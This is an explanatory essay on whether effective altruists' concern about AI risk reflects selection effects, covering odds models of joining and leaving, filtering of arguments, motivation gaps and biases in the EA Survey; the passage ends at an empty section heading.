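# Selection effects and concern about AI risk among effective altruists

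## The claim that concern about AI reflects who joins

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Quartz's *Effective altruism is trying to save mankind from extinction* dates its start to 2007, when the charity evaluator GiveWell appeared; the Centre for Effective Altruism followed in Britain in 2011. In its early years the movement was best known for directing money to health programmes in poor countries, such as bednets against malaria. Many members now also believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they rank preventing it at or near the top of the world's priorities. Most people outside the movement rank it much lower.

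Effective altruists are unusually young, male and highly educated, and critics inside and outside the movement have long suspected that this is connected to their concern about AI. These critics think members brought the concern with them when they joined, and that a different group of people who heard the same arguments would have reached a different conclusion.

### How AI came to stand beside global health

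AI risk, in this debate, means the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff list the dangers the field focuses on: biological weapons and cyber warfare that AI makes easier, manipulation of people, attacks on physical and financial infrastructure, and AI systems that go rogue. They distinguish this field from AI ethics, which deals mainly with bias, discrimination, transparency and the power of those who deploy AI.

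Concern about AI risk is older than effective altruism. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and the institute turned to the dangers in 2005. That same year, Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford to study threats to human survival. A community of "rationalists", people devoted to reasoning better, grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on the blog LessWrong. According to Campos and Schiff, this community and effective altruism increasingly influenced each other from the early 2010s on. So part of the movement's concern about AI came from people who already held it.

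The argument linking AI to charity came from longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously in deciding what to do now. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the reasoning. Future people cannot speak for themselves, and there may be an immense number of them if humanity survives. Human extinction would prevent all those lives, and compared with that loss, global poverty is, in a phrase the magazine quotes, "a rounding error".

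The EA Survey, a recurring survey of self-identified effective altruists analysed by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the best record of members' current views. Pedersen and Moss (2025) report the latest ranking of causes in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. About 1,850 respondents rated each cause on a five-step scale from no resources to top priority. AI risks and global health tied for first place. Roughly 70% of respondents put each of them at or near the top, and 35% made AI a top priority, against 30% for global health. Global health led clearly in 2015, and the average rating for AI has risen steadily since. Many members still hold other views, and every cause had some respondents who would give it nothing. The survey covers only those who choose to answer it.

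### The critics' claim

The journalist Dylan Matthews made an early, much-discussed version of the claim. He went to the EA Global conference at Google's campus in Mountain View in the summer of 2015, thinking of effective altruists as people who bought bednets and campaigned for farm animals, but most of his conversations there were about AI. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), he called the movement "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers" and thought its ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests of the movement's members". He warned that he might be overgeneralising, but wrote that the computer science majors had "convinced each other" that nothing would do more to save the world than research in their own field.

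That last remark contains two claims. One is about who was in the room, and the other is that people there with a shared interest talked each other into a conclusion that flattered them. Matthews did not claim that they had believed it before they came.

Members of the movement replied quickly. In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, one member sorted Matthews's objections into three: that work on AI risk was self-serving, that it was self-defeating, and that the case for it rested on tiny probabilities of astronomical gains. Only the first depends on who the members are. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, a group of members urged their colleagues to take Matthews seriously but disputed that the movement had lost sight of its mission, which in their view had always been to challenge received wisdom.

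Robert Wiblin gave the fullest answer to the remark about computer scientists in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (Wiblin 2015). He had begun to worry about AI as a student of genetics and economics, when the movement was much smaller. He wrote that the early believers were "more mathematicians, philosophers or interdisciplinary researchers", and that computer scientists had, if anything, resisted the idea. Campos and Schiff give this some support, reporting as a criticism that only a minority of staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had a background in technical AI research. Wiblin added that the belief was unpleasant to hold, since most early believers saw no clear solution and no part for themselves in finding one, and many became "anxious and despondent". Almost everyone he knew who was especially worried had first expected to work on something else, such as poverty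 or factory farming. A commenter pointed out that a computer scientist who wanted money and glory would do better to believe in earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary.

These points are evidence against the idea that computer scientists invented a cause to suit their skills, but weaker evidence against selection in general. Wiblin's acquaintances in 2015 were people who had joined and stayed, so they would not have included those who heard the argument, found it absurd and left. People who start out in global health can also share a way of thinking that makes them receptive to an argument about AI two years later.

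Wiblin also objected to the form of the argument, saying that if concern among computer scientists does not count because they have a vested interest, and concern among chefs and musicians does not count because they lack expertise, then nobody's judgement can count. This objection is fair against anyone who cites the group's membership as a reason to think that AI is safe. It does not refute the more modest claim that agreement among people who chose to join a group is weaker evidence than the same agreement in a group that formed some other way.

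Later critics focused more on who the members were. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, described effective altruists as "an overwhelmingly white male group based largely out of Oxford University and Silicon valley". Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, objected mainly to the group's influence, writing that its ideology was driving the research agenda in AI.

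The most detailed version came from members of the movement. In January 2023 a group called ConcernedEAs posted a long essay, *Doing EA Better*, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its section on membership also appeared separately as *We are incredibly homogenous*. The group described the average effective altruist, whom they named "Sam", and blamed the movement's institutions for the uniformity: "EA institutions and norms actively and strongly select against diversity." The essay said that employers and funders often preferred inexperienced people who shared the movement's outlook to outside experts, that university recruiters targeted students like Sam, at least by proxy, and that organisations were advised to keep their staff close in values so that work would run smoothly. It also mentioned people who "left EA in disappointment or were pushed out" over unorthodox views,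 including a couple of the group's own members.

ConcernedEAs wrote from experience and gave no count of people turned away or driven out, so their essay is better evidence that selection pressures exist than of how strong they are. Their main complaint was about the quality of the movement's thinking in general, which they expected a more varied membership to improve. One respondent objected that broad agreement is not a bad sign in itself, since some policies help and others do harm, and careful thinkers may converge on the ones that help.

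A commenter on the same forum came closest to stating the claim outright, suggesting that consensus inside the movement could be just a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who is in a group rather than what happened to them there. The commenter thought this was a very important factor in the movement's thinking about AI and the long-term future. The arguments on those subjects are largely qualitative, such as the claims that a highly intelligent system could have any goal, or that most goals would lead such a system to seek power. If a group happens to find such arguments convincing, there are no measurements to correct it. The commenter accepted some of the arguments, including the one for the importance of the far future, but was still worried about selection effects.

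Matthews has since changed his mind. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" to dismiss the people he met in 2015, several of whom became leading figures in AI research. He explains that much of his scepticism came from the group's small size. He had reasoned that if the danger were real, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be responding to it. He now trusts those institutions' foresight less and the group's more. He notes that he now works for Coefficient Giving, the funder he once profiled under its former name, Open Philanthropy. His retraction covers the importance of AI and the speed of its progress more than the probability of catastrophe, on which he says the people he met disagreed then and still do. It also does not settle whether selection effects shaped the group's views, because a group can be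 right about something its members were disposed to believe from the start.

### Three routes to agreement

Suppose nearly everyone in a community garden opposes chemical weedkiller. Perhaps the people who wanted plots there already disliked weedkiller (entry selection). Perhaps gardeners who sprayed grew tired of disapproving looks and gave up their plots (differential exit). Or perhaps most people came with no opinion and turned against weedkiller after talking to their neighbours (persuasion). A poll of the current gardeners would give the same result in each case.

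Entry selection, differential exit and persuasion can all operate in effective altruism. Quartz tells readers they have probably come across the movement if they work in computer science, recently graduated from an elite university or frequent "highly rational" corners of the internet, so entry selection begins before anyone attends a meeting. The exiles whom ConcernedEAs describe are a case of differential exit, and members who stay but stop answering surveys also count as exits for the purposes of a survey. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* describes a typical setting for persuasion, Harvard's Arete Fellowship, a seven-week introductory course that covers a different topic each week. One of its organisers guessed that about 40 students had taken part the previous autumn.

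Such a course also shows how hard it is to separate persuasion from selection. A student who finishes it worried about AI may have been persuaded by an argument she first met there. But she had already chosen to spend seven weeks on how to do the most good, which most Harvard students had not done, and classmates who disliked the tone may have dropped out. Even if the course changed her mind, the average concern among those who finished would be weak evidence of how it would affect a student picked at random.

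People who became worried about AI after joining effective altruism were not necessarily persuaded by good evidence. Members can also change their minds because funders support some conclusions more readily than others, because they defer to leaders as newcomers, or because they want to advance their careers or win their friends' approval. If every member had become worried only after joining, that would rule out entry selection on the belief itself, but it would not show whether the worry was justified.

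### Concern and risk estimates

Concern about AI is how high a priority a person gives to reducing AI risk, while a risk estimate is the probability the person gives to an AI catastrophe by some date. Pedersen and Moss measured concern, using a question about how many resources each cause should get rather than about the probability of a catastrophe.

The expected number of lives saved by work on AI risk is roughly *p* × *f* × *N*, where *p* is the risk estimate, *f* is the fraction of that risk the work would remove, and *N* is the number of lives at stake. A person can therefore hold *p* low and still put AI first if *N* is large enough. Matthews met an extreme version of this reasoning in 2015. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021) reproduces a passage from his article in which he gives the common response to his doubts, that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of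 reducing AI risk would still beat work on poverty because 10^52 future people might depend on it. On those numbers, work with a one in 10^40 chance of saving them all has an expected value of 10^12 lives, more than a hundred times the present population of the world. Matthews answered that "you could use this logic to defend just about anything".

Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly not kill everyone can still choose the top of the survey's scale. The forum post *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* argues that a chance of 1% or more of an AI catastrophe within one's own lifetime is enough to make AI a priority. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, even without counting future generations.

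The reverse combination also exists. The despondent early believers Wiblin describes thought the danger was real but saw nothing they could do about it, so *f* in the formula was close to zero. Someone in that position might reasonably donate to a malaria charity.

Concern about AI therefore depends on values and attitudes to long odds as well as beliefs about AI, and the survey has some evidence of this. Respondents who were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects, who accepted a higher chance of achieving nothing, or who gave the long-term future most weight tended to rate AI higher. The associations were moderate, and stronger for AI than for other threats to human survival. They do not show which came first, since someone already worried about AI has a reason to warm to the ideas that justify the worry. But if the movement attracts people willing to back long shots, its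 members could be far more concerned about AI than the public is while agreeing with the public about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Demographics and dispositions

Some critics also use "who joins" to mean demographics, such as gender, age, ethnicity and class, while others mean dispositions, the values, interests and habits of thought that people bring with them. Gebru's description is almost wholly demographic. Matthews wrote about race, sex and occupation in 2015, but in 2026 he looked back and said the people worried about AI had been united by "an openness to the idea that AI could prove hugely important", which is a disposition. ConcernedEAs combine the two in their portrait of Sam, a white man in his twenties or thirties from an upper-middle-class Western family. He is also a utilitarian (he judges acts by their effect on total well-being) and an atheist who prizes intelligence,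 thinks space is "really cool" and read LessWrong as a teenager.

Demographic traits can be correlated with the traits that make people receptive to AI risk without affecting opinion themselves. If a taste for abstract argument about the far future makes people receptive, and that taste is at present more common among young men with degrees in mathematics or philosophy, the movement would fill up with such men even if neither their sex nor their age affected their opinions. A survey would find the women in the movement just as worried as the men, because the women who joined would share the same taste. Equal concern among men and women would therefore not rule out selection, and a shortage of women would not establish it.

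Each claim needs separate evidence, and the remedies differ. If the movement selects people by disposition, recruiting many more women through the same blogs and philosophy seminars could leave its average concern about AI unchanged.

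## How selection alone can produce agreement

A group can be far more concerned about AI than the population it drew its members from, even if no member ever changed their mind. The strength of selection this would require can be calculated.

### The odds of concern

Call people concerned if they would rate AI a top priority, the highest step on the EA Survey's scale. The source population is everyone who might have joined effective altruism, and *c* is the share of it that is concerned. The odds of concern are the number of concerned people for each unconcerned one, *c* / (1 − *c*). Let *r* be how many times likelier a concerned person is to join than an unconcerned one, and let *q* be how many times likelier a concerned member is to stay. Then

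odds in the group = *c* / (1 − *c*) × *r* × *q*

Here *r* measures entry selection and *q* measures differential exit. Population size and the overall rate of joining cancel out, so the result is the same whether the movement recruits one person in a hundred or one in a million.

In the *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, 35% of respondents made AI a top priority, which gives odds of 0.35 / 0.65, or 0.538. Suppose 10% of the source population would have done the same, for odds of 0.111. If nobody changed their mind after joining, *r* × *q* has to be about 4.85, the ratio of the two odds.

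Two fairly mild filters can raise the share of people concerned about AI risk from 10% to 35%. In a hypothetical source population of 100,000, 10,000 people are concerned and 90,000 are not. If 1% of the unconcerned and 2.2% of the concerned join the movement, it gains 900 unconcerned members and 220 concerned ones. If 40% of the unconcerned members and 88% of the concerned ones then stay, 360 unconcerned and about 194 concerned members remain, so about 35% are concerned.

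If selection played no part, 10 of every 100 members would have arrived concerned, and 25 of the other 90, or 28%, would have had to change their minds. It is easy to believe that years of argument did this. But the people who join a movement are a small and unusual fraction of those who could, so it is also easy to believe that concerned people were 4.85 times as likely to join.

Mixtures of the two work just as well. Each row below ends with 35% of members concerned.

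| *r* × *q* | Concerned members after selection alone | Change of mind needed to reach 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% of the unconcerned become concerned |
| 2 | 18% | 21% of the unconcerned become concerned |
| 3 | 25% | 13% of the unconcerned become concerned |
| 4.85 | 35% | none |
| 8 | 47% | 26% of the concerned stop being concerned |

In the last row, strong enough selection could make members much more concerned than outsiders even if the movement's discussions had, on balance, made people less worried.

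The 10% is an assumption, and the result for selection depends heavily on it. If 5% of the source population is concerned, *r* × *q* has to be about 10, and if 20% is concerned, it has to be about 2.2. The figure for persuasion changes much less, from 32% to 19%. So anyone who explains the movement's concern by selection alone has to say who the source population is. If it is the adult population of a whole country, *r* probably has to be large. If it is regular readers of rationalist blogs, *r* might be close to 1, but only because much of the selection happened before they became regular readers.

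The model also treats selection and persuasion as separate steps, but in a real group each strengthens the other. Suppose that unconcerned members change their minds at a rate equal to half the share of concerned people around them. In a group with no selection, where 10% are concerned, 5% of the rest convert and the share rises to 14.5%. If selection has already raised the share to 25%, 12.5% of the rest convert and the share reaches 34%. Selection alone added 15 points and influence alone added 4.5, but together they added more than 24. About five of those points come from the interaction between the two, so there is no exact percentage that selection explains.

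According to *Extremism and Social Learning*, people who discuss their views in a group often come away with more extreme versions of them. Some of this could be rational, because other people's opinions are evidence. But the paper argues that in many settings people are "Credulous Bayesians", who revise their beliefs in light of what others tell them without allowing enough for the peculiarities of the group, such as everyone relying on the same sources. A newcomer who meets ten worried people at a meeting may treat their opinions as ten independent pieces of evidence, even if all ten formed them from the same book.

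Selection can also act on receptiveness instead of belief, as it may have done with the students who chose Harvard's introductory course. Suppose nobody in the source population has thought about AI, but 10% would become concerned if they heard the argument. If those people are 4.85 times as likely as the others to join and stay, 35% of members will become concerned when they hear it. All of them will have become concerned after joining, and each could honestly describe the argument that convinced them. The same argument would convince only 10% of the source population.

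### Members who leave

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared differential exit to a method physicists use to cool a cloud of atoms. They hold the cloud in a trap that only the fastest atoms can escape. Each escaping atom takes more than the average amount of energy with it, so the remaining cloud is colder. Yudkowsky thought a group might similarly become more fanatical as its doubters left.

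The idea came up again after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. Within weeks, a forum user, freedomandutility (2022), speculated in *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now* that the people who held the movement's beliefs least strongly were probably leaving, and that those who stayed might be worse at noticing their own mistakes.

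The odds formula shows roughly how large such an effect could be. Suppose that in one bad year 20% of the unconcerned members leave and only 10% of the concerned members do. The unconcerned leave at twice the rate, but *q* is the ratio of the staying rates, 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so a group that was 35% concerned becomes 38% concerned. Five such years in a row would bring it to 49%. Departures can change a group a great deal, but those caused by a single scandal probably won't unless they are very lopsided.

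It is also unclear who would leave. In *Motivation gaps*, the blogger titotal (2024), who is sceptical of AI risk, expected people who care about other causes to leave. A member who works on global health can move to a global health agency, where all of the money goes to that cause, and a donor who wants to buy bednets needs only GiveWell's latest recommendations. That seems right, but people worried about AI can now also work on AI safety at a company or a government institute without calling themselves effective altruists. If enough of them do, *q* could fall below 1.

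### What one survey cannot separate

A single survey of current members, like the poll of gardeners, cannot show which row of the table is correct. The same problem arises in the study of social networks. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, considered three reasons why connected people behave alike: they formed ties because they were already similar (homophily), they influenced each other (contagion), or their own traits drove their behaviour. They showed that researchers generally cannot separate these explanations using observational data without strong assumptions, either about how the process works or about whether they have measured every trait that matters.

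They also found that simple imitation can produce a substantial correlation between a lasting trait and a choice, even when the trait does not incline anyone towards the choice. Suppose concern about AI had started by chance with a few mathematicians and spread by imitation among their friends, who were mostly mathematicians. A survey might then find mathematicians more concerned than other members, even though being a mathematician did not incline anyone towards concern.

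*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives an example of how selection can be mistaken for influence. Two students become friends because both are recovering from injuries, which also cause them to gain weight. An observer who didn't know about the injuries might conclude that one friend's weight gain had caused the other's. People who spend time together also share surroundings that can affect them all. For example, the release of a striking new AI system could raise concern among effective altruists who had never discussed it with each other, as well as among people outside the movement.

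The EA Survey asks respondents to rate their own involvement in the movement on five levels. Pedersen and Moss found that engagement was a better predictor of how people rated causes than age, gender, ethnicity or student status. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, and less engaged ones 29.7%. Deeper involvement may persuade people to favor these causes, but it is just as possible that people already worried about AI find more to do in the movement and so become more involved, or that engaged members who cared about other causes drifted away.

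To separate the explanations, researchers would need several kinds of data:

- The views of people before they had heard of the movement, both those who went on to join and those who did not. This would give *c* and *r* directly.
- Answers from the same members year after year (panel data), which would show how many changed their minds.
- The views of people who left, recorded before they went, which would give *q*.
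- The views of similar outsiders over the same years, to allow for events that affected everyone.
- The reactions of people who heard the arguments without having chosen to, which would show whether receptiveness was itself selected.

In the 2019 EA Survey, climate change received more "top priority" ratings than AI risk, reversing the previous year's order. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* notes that the lack of panel data makes this change harder to interpret. Adjusting for members' traits is a poor substitute for panel data because it can work only if researchers have measured all the traits that affect who joins. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, that generally takes extremely rich and expensive data.

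### Doubters who stop listening

Selection continues after a person joins, and even after they start to read about AI. The case for AI risk is a series of arguments, and people can abandon it at any step. The economist Philip Trammell explained the consequences in an essay that Noosphere89 (2025) reposted on LessWrong under the title *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* His examples of uncommon beliefs were that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent, and that Sikhism is true.

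In Trammell's account, someone hears a first round of arguments for such a claim. How compelling the round seems to them is its true strength plus a random error that averages zero. If it doesn't seem compelling enough, they drop the subject. If it does, they raise their remaining objections, an advocate answers with a second round, and the process repeats. After a few rounds, most of the people who have engaged deeply with the arguments believe the claim. But the later arguments reached only people whom the earlier ones had convinced. If a random sample of people had to hear every round, most would not be persuaded.

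Suppose the case for concern about AI risk has five steps, and 80% of the people who reach each step accept it. Of 1,000 people who start, 800 accept the first step, 640 the second, 512 the third, 410 the fourth and 328 the fifth. The 33% who finish all believe the conclusion, whether or not it is true.

Those 328 people cannot easily see the filter, because everyone else who followed the argument to the end agrees with them. Any critic they meet rejects a step that four out of five people who considered it found convincing. The critics also disagree with each other. Of the 672 who dropped out, 200 did so at the first step, 160 at the second, 128 at the third, 102 at the fourth and 82 at the fifth, so only 30% of the sceptics share even the most common objection. Two thirds of the people who began rejected the argument at some step, but to a believer they seem to have no agreed case, and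 each seems to be making a mistake that most people can see.

The 80% is the share of listeners who accept a step, not the probability that the step is true. A careful listener who thought each step 80% likely, given the ones before it, would give the conclusion a probability of 33%. A listener who instead treats each step as settled once it seems likely enough will be far too confident in the conclusion, and this would happen even if nobody dropped out. Such overconfidence weakens high risk estimates more than it weakens the case for making AI a priority, since 33% is still plenty for anyone who thinks a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough.

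Unanimity at the end of the chain is almost no evidence that the arguments are strong, but the number of people who finish is some evidence. If an argument's true strength falls short of what a typical listener requires by half a standard deviation of the random error, about 31% of listeners will accept it. After three rounds with arguments this weak, 3% remain. They agree with each other as completely as the 33% in the example above, and if a million people heard the first round, there would be 29,000 of them, enough to fill conferences. The useful figure is therefore the share of all starters who finish, which a movement rarely knows because nobody counted the people who left unconvinced.

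Noosphere89 added that in some fields a few exceptionally able people see things long before anyone else, so a small group with an extreme claim may have understood something that others have missed. To outsiders, that group looks the same as one whose doubters have all left.

The LessWrong user Charlie Steiner thought the model was unrealistic in assuming that people hear arguments in strict order and stop at the first bad one. They may instead hear a bit of everything and lose patience with the whole. Steiner added that this would not change much, which seems correct, since the people who remain are still those who found the arguments most appealing.

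Another user, 1a3orn, made the problem look worse by comparing it to advance-fee fraud. An implausible opening story drives away anyone sceptical enough to cause trouble later, so the swindler spends time only on likely victims. Similarly, a movement whose first step is weak will face fewer objections to its later ones. In the five-step example, if only 20% accepted the first step, 200 people instead of 800 would examine the second. 1a3orn meant that belief systems with this structure tend to survive, not that anyone plans this.

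Raemon, who came to believe in AI risk over about four years, raised the most serious objection. Raemon at first held back, suspecting that clever arguments could convince people of something false. Reading the critics, who did not seem to have understood the main points, helped change Raemon's mind. Noosphere89 replied that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but that the filter is so strong and so hard to remove that arguments can provide only limited evidence.

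Raemon is right that people should judge arguments by reading them and the replies to them, and no model of who drops out can show that a particular step is wrong. But someone who has accepted every step will think the objections of people who didn't are weak, whether or not the conclusion is true, so Raemon's impression of the critics is weaker evidence than it seems. Raemon's passing remark that some critics now engage with most of the real points is more useful. Raemon added that a few offer other ways of looking at the problem that might change what people should do about it, though none had made a sensible case that AI is not extremely risky. In Trammell's simplest model such critics cannot exist, because everyone who hears the whole case believes it. Informed critics like these are the best check on the selection effect, and a reader can learn more from one of them than from another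 hundred people who agree.

### Arguments that nobody writes down

Trammell's model takes the arguments as given and describes who hears them all. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in 2023 that the arguments themselves are also selected, because people look for and spread arguments for AI risk more than arguments against it.

titotal's *Motivation gaps* gives the most detailed explanation of why that would happen. People who think AI may kill everyone have an overwhelming reason to say so, to raise money, and to prepare answers to common objections. People who think it won't have no such reason. They may be annoyed that others are wrong, but they have climate change or their own jobs to worry about. In April 2024 titotal put the funding of AI safety at half a billion dollars, with dozens of organisations and hundreds of full-time employees, and knew of practically no organisation devoted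 to scepticism about extinction from AI.

titotal imagines a school leaver called Emily who reads a careers article about AI risk, goes to a local meeting and finds dozens of clever people who are convinced. She then searches conscientiously for the other side. She finds short dismissals, insults and jokes, and the people at the meeting have a polished reply to each. She concludes that the risk is high and starts a career in AI policy. In titotal's view she has made a mistake, because the sceptics who would have written calm, careful criticism mostly didn't bother. Those who did write had some other motive, such as anger at the movement, political hostility, dislike of its leaders or the fun of mocking it, and their motives affected the quality of their work.

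Selection can mislead people even when no one lies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, a 2018 modelling paper, simulates scientists who gather evidence on two theories and a propagandist who passes on to policy makers only the results that favour the worse one. The results are all real, the scientists are unbiased, and the policy makers also hear directly from some of them. Yet in many runs the policy makers become nearly certain of the false theory while the scientists settle on the true one. The AI debate has no such propagandist, but a difference in motivation between believers and sceptics can filter arguments in the same way. Suppose each side has 20 equally good arguments to be worked out, and believers write up 16 of theirs while sceptics write up 4. A reader who weighs everything in print carefully and fairly will find the believers' case four times as strong.

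A commenter on titotal's essay objected, as Wiblin had in 2015, that early advocates had little to gain, and added that good work on both sides comes from people devoted to finding the truth. Others replied that motivation is necessary for good work but not sufficient, and that people who choose to work full-time on AI risk disproportionately already think the risk is large. The objection doesn't affect titotal's main argument, because believing in the risk is itself a motive, with or without a salary.

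Some arguments may also be missing from the believers' side. Someone who had worked out an easy way to build a lethal AI system would have a strong argument for a high risk estimate and a good reason not to publish it. Nobody knows how many such arguments exist, if any, and secret arguments can't explain the concern of the many members who have never heard them.

The motivation gap also doesn't show that the more motivated side is wrong. titotal gives the example of the ozone layer, where the people alarmed about the chemicals destroying it were far more motivated than those who were unconcerned, and were right. The gap can also shrink. Fossil fuel companies gave climate sceptics money and a motive, and titotal expected technology companies to do the same for sceptics of AI risk once regulation threatened their profits. The reasonable response to a motivation gap is to disregard the number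 and polish of the arguments as evidence and ask how good the sceptics' case would be if as many people had worked on it, though titotal admits that this is hard.

As titotal also concedes, the gap does not explain why effective altruists settled on AI in particular. People who believe in any threat to human survival have the same urgent reason to find and spread arguments about it. Yet in the 2024 survey only 15% of respondents called biosecurity a top priority, less than half the figure for AI. Either the arguments about AI are better, or the people who join effective altruism are more receptive to them than to arguments about pandemics.

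## Who answers surveys of effective altruists

The EA Survey includes only members who choose to answer it, which adds another selection effect to those that shaped the movement.

### How the survey reaches people

The wiki page *Effective Altruism Survey* calls the survey annual, but results exist only for 2014, 2015, each year from 2017 to 2020, 2022 and 2024. Rethink Priorities planned a smaller interim survey for 2025 and a full one for 2026, but by mid-June 2026 David Moss, who leads its survey work, had posted no results from either. At that point, the newest answers came from the 2024 survey, which opened in December 2024.

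In *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), Rethink Priorities invited everyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was engaged with its community, "however loosely". The main section took about ten minutes, and one respondent drawn at random would get $1,000 to give to charity. The announcement also gave readers a link to share.

Rethink Priorities tracks which link each respondent used to reach the survey. According to the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, the movement's official newsletter brought in 1,228 people that year, about a third of everyone tracked, followed by the EA Forum with 441 and a link shared by friends with 426. Two years later the newsletter brought in 210, and the largest source was 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. The mix of respondents can therefore change between surveys because one organisation promoted the survey harder, even if the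 membership stays the same.

Statisticians call this a non-probability sample. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* contrasts it with the usual method, in which pollsters draw names at random from a list of the whole population and then pursue them until most answer. Pollsters can also correct a lopsided sample if they know the make-up of the population. For example, if women were 20% of the people at the movement's conferences but only 10% of the conference-goers who answered, analysts could give each of those women's answers about double weight. But nobody has a list of effective altruists, and there is no census or election result to check the survey against. A bigger sample of the same kinds of people would not reduce the error caused by who answers.

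Finding members through a survey of the general public would be very expensive. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 6,000 Americans for another purpose, only around 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and far fewer would have been members. In the earliest years, the analysts also drew a random sample from the movement's main Facebook group, but such a sample represents only that group.

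### The members who are probably missing

The best estimate of how many members answer comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. It compared the number of respondents from several groups with the groups' actual sizes:

- In an online workspace shared by three of the movement's organisations, 11 of the 28 people polled had taken the survey (39%).
- 613 respondents said they belonged to the EA Forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts (40%).
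- 907 respondents said they belonged to a local group, and organisers counted 2,124 regular attendees (43%).

All of these groups are made up of committed people, who would mostly choose the top two of the survey's five engagement levels. Levels 4 and 5 are for members who have, for instance, attended a major conference or worked for one of the movement's organisations. Level 3 is for people who have followed several articles, podcasts or events and sometimes consider the movement's principles when choosing a job or a charity. Levels 1 and 2 are for people who have only heard of the movement or read a little about it.

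Rethink Priorities expected less engaged people to be less likely to answer, because they come across the link less often and care less about the results. Its estimate of the movement's size depends on how large that difference is. The 2019 sample had 926 respondents at the top two levels of engagement, and a 40% response rate implies 2,315 such people. If 30% of the people at level 3 answered, there were about 2,400 of them, but if only 10% did, there were about 7,300. Its central estimate for levels 3 to 5 together was 6,500 people.

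The shortage of less engaged respondents affects survey results on concern about AI. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize* reports that in 2024 less engaged respondents rated climate change and global health higher than highly engaged ones did, and AI lower. On average, respondents would have given longtermist causes 35.0% of the movement's resources. Highly engaged respondents would have given 38.9% and the rest 29.7%, which implies that about 58% of respondents were highly engaged. If highly engaged members were four times as likely to answer as the others, as in the more pessimistic 2019 estimate, they would make up only about a quarter of the membership. The average across all members would then be about 32%, so even this large gap in response rates would change the figure by only three points.

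That calculation assumes that less engaged people who answer have the same views as less engaged people who don't, which is doubtful. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to charity, had about 4,400 members in 2018, and only 19% of them took that year's survey. Rethink Priorities suspects that many of the others are not involved in the movement at all. They may give to a malaria charity every year and never open the EA Forum. Whether they count as effective altruists is partly a matter of definition, but including them would probably lower the movement's average concern about AI.

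Some people at the other end of the scale may be missing too. Rethink Priorities had heard that some senior figures feared readers would recognise them from their answers, although it saw no such risk in the redacted data it publishes.

The number of people who answered the survey's gender question fell from 3,245 in 2022 to 1,916 in 2024. The survey cannot show whether the movement shrank or its members became less likely to respond.

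### What the sensitivity tests show

Rethink Priorities cannot weight its results to a known population, so it tests how much they would change if it had over- or undercounted some kinds of respondent. Its *Demographics* does this for the 2020 survey, starting with the link that people followed to the survey. The last column below gives the share who rated at least one longtermist cause as highly as any other cause, without separating AI from other longtermist causes.

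| Link followed in 2020 | Respondents | Men | Average engagement (1 to 5) | Longtermist cause rated highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 465 | 70% | 2.9 | 50% |
| EA Forum | 407 | 73% | 4.0 | 57% |
| Local groups | 313 | 63% | 3.6 | 51% |
| Email to earlier respondents | 219 | 83% | 3.6 | 49% |
| EA Newsletter | 210 | 70% | 3.1 | 50% |
| Shared link | 208 | 59% | 3.5 | 48% |
| LessWrong or Slate Star Codex | 90 | 84% | 2.6 | 46% |
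| Giving What We Can | 37 | 73% | 3.3 | 25% |

The share of men among respondents varies with the link they followed to the survey, from 59% to 83% among links with more than 200 respondents. The overall figure of 71% could therefore be several points too high or too low. Rethink Priorities considers the full range far too wide as an estimate of the true share, because the movement's members can't almost all resemble the people who followed a single link.

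Cause priorities vary much less, except among the few people who came through Giving What We Can. People who came through links on LessWrong and Slate Star Codex, another blog popular with rationalists, were less likely than average to rate a longtermist cause highest. This is surprising because critics often blame rationalists for the movement's interest in AI. Tripling the number of people who came through these links would move the overall figure by less than one point, so the figure depends little on whether the survey includes too many of them. That doesn't show that rationalists had little influence on the movement, since many committed members who read LessWrong will have come through the EA Forum or a local group.

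Rethink Priorities also compared respondents by how willing they were to be surveyed again, on the theory that reluctant respondents are more like people who don't answer at all. Men made up 60% of those who did not agree to take another EA Survey and 73% of those willing to take both the next EA Survey and other surveys. Average engagement was 3.0 in the first group and 3.7 in the second, and the share rating a longtermist cause highest was 46% in the first and 53% in the second. Late respondents gave longtermist causes about the same priority as early ones.

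If the theory is right, the survey overstates support for longtermist causes by a few points at most. But people who answer reluctantly are quite different from people who have stopped reading anything the movement sends out, and these tests cannot measure the views of the second group.

### The 2024 respondents

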